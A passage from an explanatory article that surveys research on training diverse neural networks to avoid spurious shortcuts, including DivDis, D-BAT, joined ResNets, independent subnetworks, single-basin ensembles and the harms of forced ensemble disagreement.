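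Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, altered so that every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Two ordinary networks reached 34.8%, and DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. Teney and colleagues' penalty reached 33.4%, but Lee and colleagues trained just two models with it, and the results on the collages show that it benefits from many more. Unlike ordinary training, DivDis also used unlabelled pictures that break the link between bird and background.

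### One model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train whole networks in sequence, because training them together was unstable. The first trains normally. The second also has to fit the labelled data, but for each unlabelled picture its loss includes a multiple of

−log(p₁(A) p₂(B) + p₁(B) p₂(A)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that they disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. When both models are 99% sure, the penalty is 3.92 if they agree and 0.02 if they don't. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if the first model uses only colour, the best second model in a simple case like this one uses only shape.

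The tests of D-BAT, the new method, paired an easy clue with a harder one during training, then made only the harder one informative. The D-BAT figures are for the better of two models.

| Easy clue and harder clue | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures like the test pictures | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of a digit | 12% | 90% | 90% |
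| Digit and clothing | 53% | 95% | 89% |
| Digit and photograph | 50% | 73% | 58% |

For the coloured digits, the last column comes from an easier version with five digits instead of ten, on which ordinary training reached 27%. The benefit varied on data with less extreme coincidences. Accuracy at detecting tumours in images from a new hospital rose from 80.3% to 93.1%, but on a set of household objects the change from 50.4% to 51.1% was within the noise.

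### The wrong unlabelled data

Both methods depend on what the unlabelled pictures contain. The next table uses the circles and squares again to show how the penalty for a colour model paired with a shape model changes with the share of mixed pictures. The mixed pictures are split equally between their two kinds, and the remaining pictures are split equally between the two training kinds.

| Share of mixed pictures | DivDis penalty (0.69 for two colour heads) | D-BAT penalty (3.92 for two colour models) |
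|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 3.92 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

DivDis works best when colour and shape give opposite answers on half the pictures. If they disagree on every picture, DivDis treats a model that uses colour and a model that uses shape as copies of each other. D-BAT works best when colour and shape disagree on every picture. If they disagree on fewer, D-BAT also pushes the second model to give wrong answers on pictures like those in the training set.

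Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found this sensitivity in practice. Each method worked best with a particular kind of unlabelled data and could do much worse with other kinds. Training more hypotheses didn't solve the problem. Pagliardini and colleagues describe another failure. If the unlabelled pictures are easy to recognise as a separate set, the second model can learn to disagree on those alone, without learning a new clue from the training pictures.

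### Choosing between the rules

The training data can't show which rule is right, and neither can held-out examples of the same kind, so choosing a rule requires other information. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, ask for labels for the top few, and keep the most accurate head. They normally use 16 labels, but one was enough in a task that paired digits with photographs. In the circles-and-squares example, the label of a single red square is enough to identify the right rule. If pictures were drawn at random from the balanced set instead, five would include at least one mixed picture 97% of the time.

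A person can also choose between the heads without new labels, by checking which part of the image each one responds to. If one head responds to the drain and the other to the lung, a doctor knows to keep the one that responds to the lung.

Selection can't make up for a lack of variety among the networks. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to two bird classifiers trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only 36.0%, because neither classifier had learned to ignore the background.

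This is a serious problem for the forum proposal, which relies on gradient descent to select the winning circuit. If two circuits fit the training data equally well, the training loss doesn't favour the one that will work on different data, and gradient descent may keep whichever is easier to learn.

### Several small networks or one large one

The evidence so far doesn't show whether a large network explores as widely as several small ones. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, compared the two directly. They trained four copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet from different seeds and joined the outputs of their last hidden layers. They also trained the same joined architecture as a single network. They then froze the learned features and trained a linear classifier on them for new tasks, including iNaturalist, a large set of wildlife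 photographs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 24 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One ResNet50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet50s trained as one network | 94 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet50s trained separately, then joined | 94 | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

The last two rows have the same architecture and number of parameters, so the difference in their results comes from how they were trained. When the four parts were trained as one network, their ImageNet accuracies differed by up to 73 percentage points, and Zhang and Bottou conclude that the network relied on only one of them. The four-times-wider network matched the separately trained ones on ImageNet, but its features were much less useful for the wildlife task.

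Another experiment suggests that a single run finds varied features but doesn't keep them. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of one network during training with large steps, then joined their features. On new classes with a few examples each, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single snapshot. The network seems to search for features one after another more than in parallel.

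Weight decay may be one reason networks drop features. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the same features fell from 49.7% to 29.2%. A feature that duplicates others on the training task can be valuable on a new one, so randomising it could hurt performance on the new task.

Different seeds gave useful variety on ImageNet but none on the collages. ImageNet probably offers many clues of similar difficulty, so the seed can determine which ones a network learns. In the collages, the digit was so much easier to learn than the other clues that the seed made no difference.

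### Making room for independent subnetworks

A single network can hold several independent solutions if the training task requires it. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) gave one network three pictures at a time and three heads, each trained to classify a different picture. The pictures were drawn independently, so the features of one didn't help classify another. At test time, they gave the network three copies of the same picture and averaged its three predictions. This setup added only 0.03% to the number of parameters.

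The network divided itself among the three inputs, with nearly every internal unit responding to just one of them. The heads' predictions differed about as often as those of separately trained networks. When three heads shared a single picture instead, their predictions were nearly identical. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network reached 79.8% accuracy, three heads on one picture reached 79.5%, the three-picture network reached 82.0%, and four separate networks reached 82.7%.

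So the ordinary network had spare capacity for two more solutions, and normal training hadn't used it for independent attempts at the task. But accuracy peaked at two to four subnetworks, and ResNet50 couldn't support even two fully independent ones on ImageNet. It did better when both inputs were the same picture 60% of the time, which let the subnetworks share features. Havasi and colleagues also repeated examples within each batch, so training took about as much compute as training an ensemble of separate networks.

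However, independent subnetworks can still use the same strategy. These were as varied as networks trained from different seeds, so on the collages, three subnetworks would probably all rely on the digit.

### Variety within one basin

The LessWrong objection that a network can't be in several basins at once would matter less if one basin contained enough variety. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested this with groups of five image classifiers. It treated networks as sharing a basin if averaging their weights didn't significantly reduce accuracy. For networks trained from different seeds on Tiny ImageNet, averaging the weights reduced accuracy by 54 percentage points.

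To keep five networks in one basin, Lion and colleagues trained a single network for a while, then continued from that point five times, each with the data in a different order. In a second version, each of the five also learned to imitate the outputs of a network from a different basin. The table gives the results for ResNet20 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Five networks | Average accuracy of one | Accuracy when their predictions are averaged | Gain |
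|---|---|---|---|
| Different basins | 55.4% | 62.9% | 7.5 |
| One basin | 55.8% | 59.8% | 4.0 |
| One basin, with imitation | 58.7% | 62.6% | 3.9 |
| Different basins, with imitation | 58.7% | 63.3% | 4.6 |

With imitation, the single-basin group nearly matched the ordinary group from different basins. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains much of what can be found in other basins, but training can't easily find it unaided. They say the result is less clear for vision transformers, where a larger gap remained.

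Imitation improved each single-basin network by about three points, but it didn't increase the gain from averaging, and the networks didn't become as complementary as ordinary networks from different basins. Imitation helped the group from different basins much less, so Lion and colleagues think its general benefits don't explain the result. Even so, good accuracy within one basin doesn't show that it contains as many distinct solutions as several basins do.

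### When disagreement does harm

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks, and used four loss terms to encourage or discourage disagreement on the training examples. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it harmed 61% of 134 ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%.

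These percentages depend on how strongly Abe and colleagues pushed the networks apart, since a strong enough push would harm almost any ensemble. But no strength improved more than a tenth of the large ensembles. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% when disagreement was moderately encouraged, and to 70.2% when it was encouraged more. Discouraging disagreement was usually harmless for large networks, whose ensembles did as well as before or better in 74% of 149 cases.

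An identity explains what is at stake:

loss of the averaged prediction = average loss of the members − diversity.

More diversity improves the averaged prediction only if diversity rises by more than the members' average loss. Suppose four networks each give the right answer a probability of 0.98. The averaged prediction is also 0.98, and its loss, −log 0.98, is 0.02. If one network drops to 0.10 and the others don't change, diversity rises from 0 to 0.32, but the members' average loss rises from 0.02 to 0.59. The averaged prediction falls to 0.76, and its loss rises to 0.27. When every network is already right and nearly certain, they can only differ if at least one becomes less certain of the right answer.

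On a picture that all four get wrong, a change can help. The trouble is that training can't tell in advance which test pictures those will be. Suppose extra disagreement turns a share a of the right answers wrong and a share b of the wrong answers right. For an ensemble with 95% accuracy, the change in accuracy is

0.05b − 0.95a,

so b has to be more than 19 times a for disagreement to pay off. At 70% accuracy, b needs to be only about 2.3 times a. Abe and colleagues found that most of the pictures on which disagreement rose were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. This was true of small networks as well, but they had more mistakes to correct and were less certain of their answers.

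Two further results support this explanation. Encouraging disagreement could help large networks that predict quantities instead of classes, since one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Discouraging very confident predictions during training also reduced the harm.

Abe and colleagues then combined networks with different architectures, which adds variety without making the members worse. This helped slightly, but choosing more accurate members helped far more, even though accurate networks tend to agree. With simple classifiers of handwritten digits, widening the members improved the ensemble by making them more diverse, until they were about wide enough to fit all the training data. Beyond that width, their diversity fell, but the ensemble kept improving because the individual members got better.

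DivDis and D-BAT avoid most of this problem. They train models to disagree on pictures whose labels the training data doesn't determine, and one can then select a single model instead of averaging a good rule with a bad one. Zhang and Bottou don't force disagreement, and they train a new classifier that learns how to use the joined features. Abe and colleagues show that more disagreement isn't better in itself, but they didn't test methods that vary features, weights or gradients directly, so their results don't rule out re-initialising duplicate units.

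### What makes solutions vary between seeds

A 2025 study by the Kempner Institute measured how the task, training and network size affect the variety of solutions. It covered 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The researchers trained 50 networks from different seeds on each of four tasks: remembering switches, comparing two pulses after a delay, generating waves and tracking a position. They stopped training at a fixed loss for each task to compare networks with similar performance.

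They measured variety in the networks' behaviour, internal dynamics and weights. For behaviour, they made the trials longer than in training and calculated how much the networks' errors varied. For internal dynamics, they compared the rules that best predict how each network's state changes from one step to the next. For weights, they reordered the units of one network to match another as closely as possible before measuring the difference, so that the order of the units wouldn't count as a difference.

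Harder tasks made behaviour and internal dynamics more alike but weights less alike. This held whether the researchers added channels, lengthened the delay the network had to remember across or required an additional output. Presumably fewer methods work on a harder task, but many arrangements of weights can carry them out. Stronger feature learning, in which training changes the internal features more, also made dynamics more alike and weights less alike, but its effects on behaviour were mixed.

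Larger networks were more alike on all three measures, as were networks trained with added structural constraints. The similarity among larger networks could mean that extra size doesn't mainly help them reach different strategies, since that might produce more variety between seeds. But large networks would also be alike if a wide search usually ended at the same best solution, or if each network contained the same mixture of strategies. Comparing whole networks can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to remove or swap parts inside each network to see how many strategies it holds.
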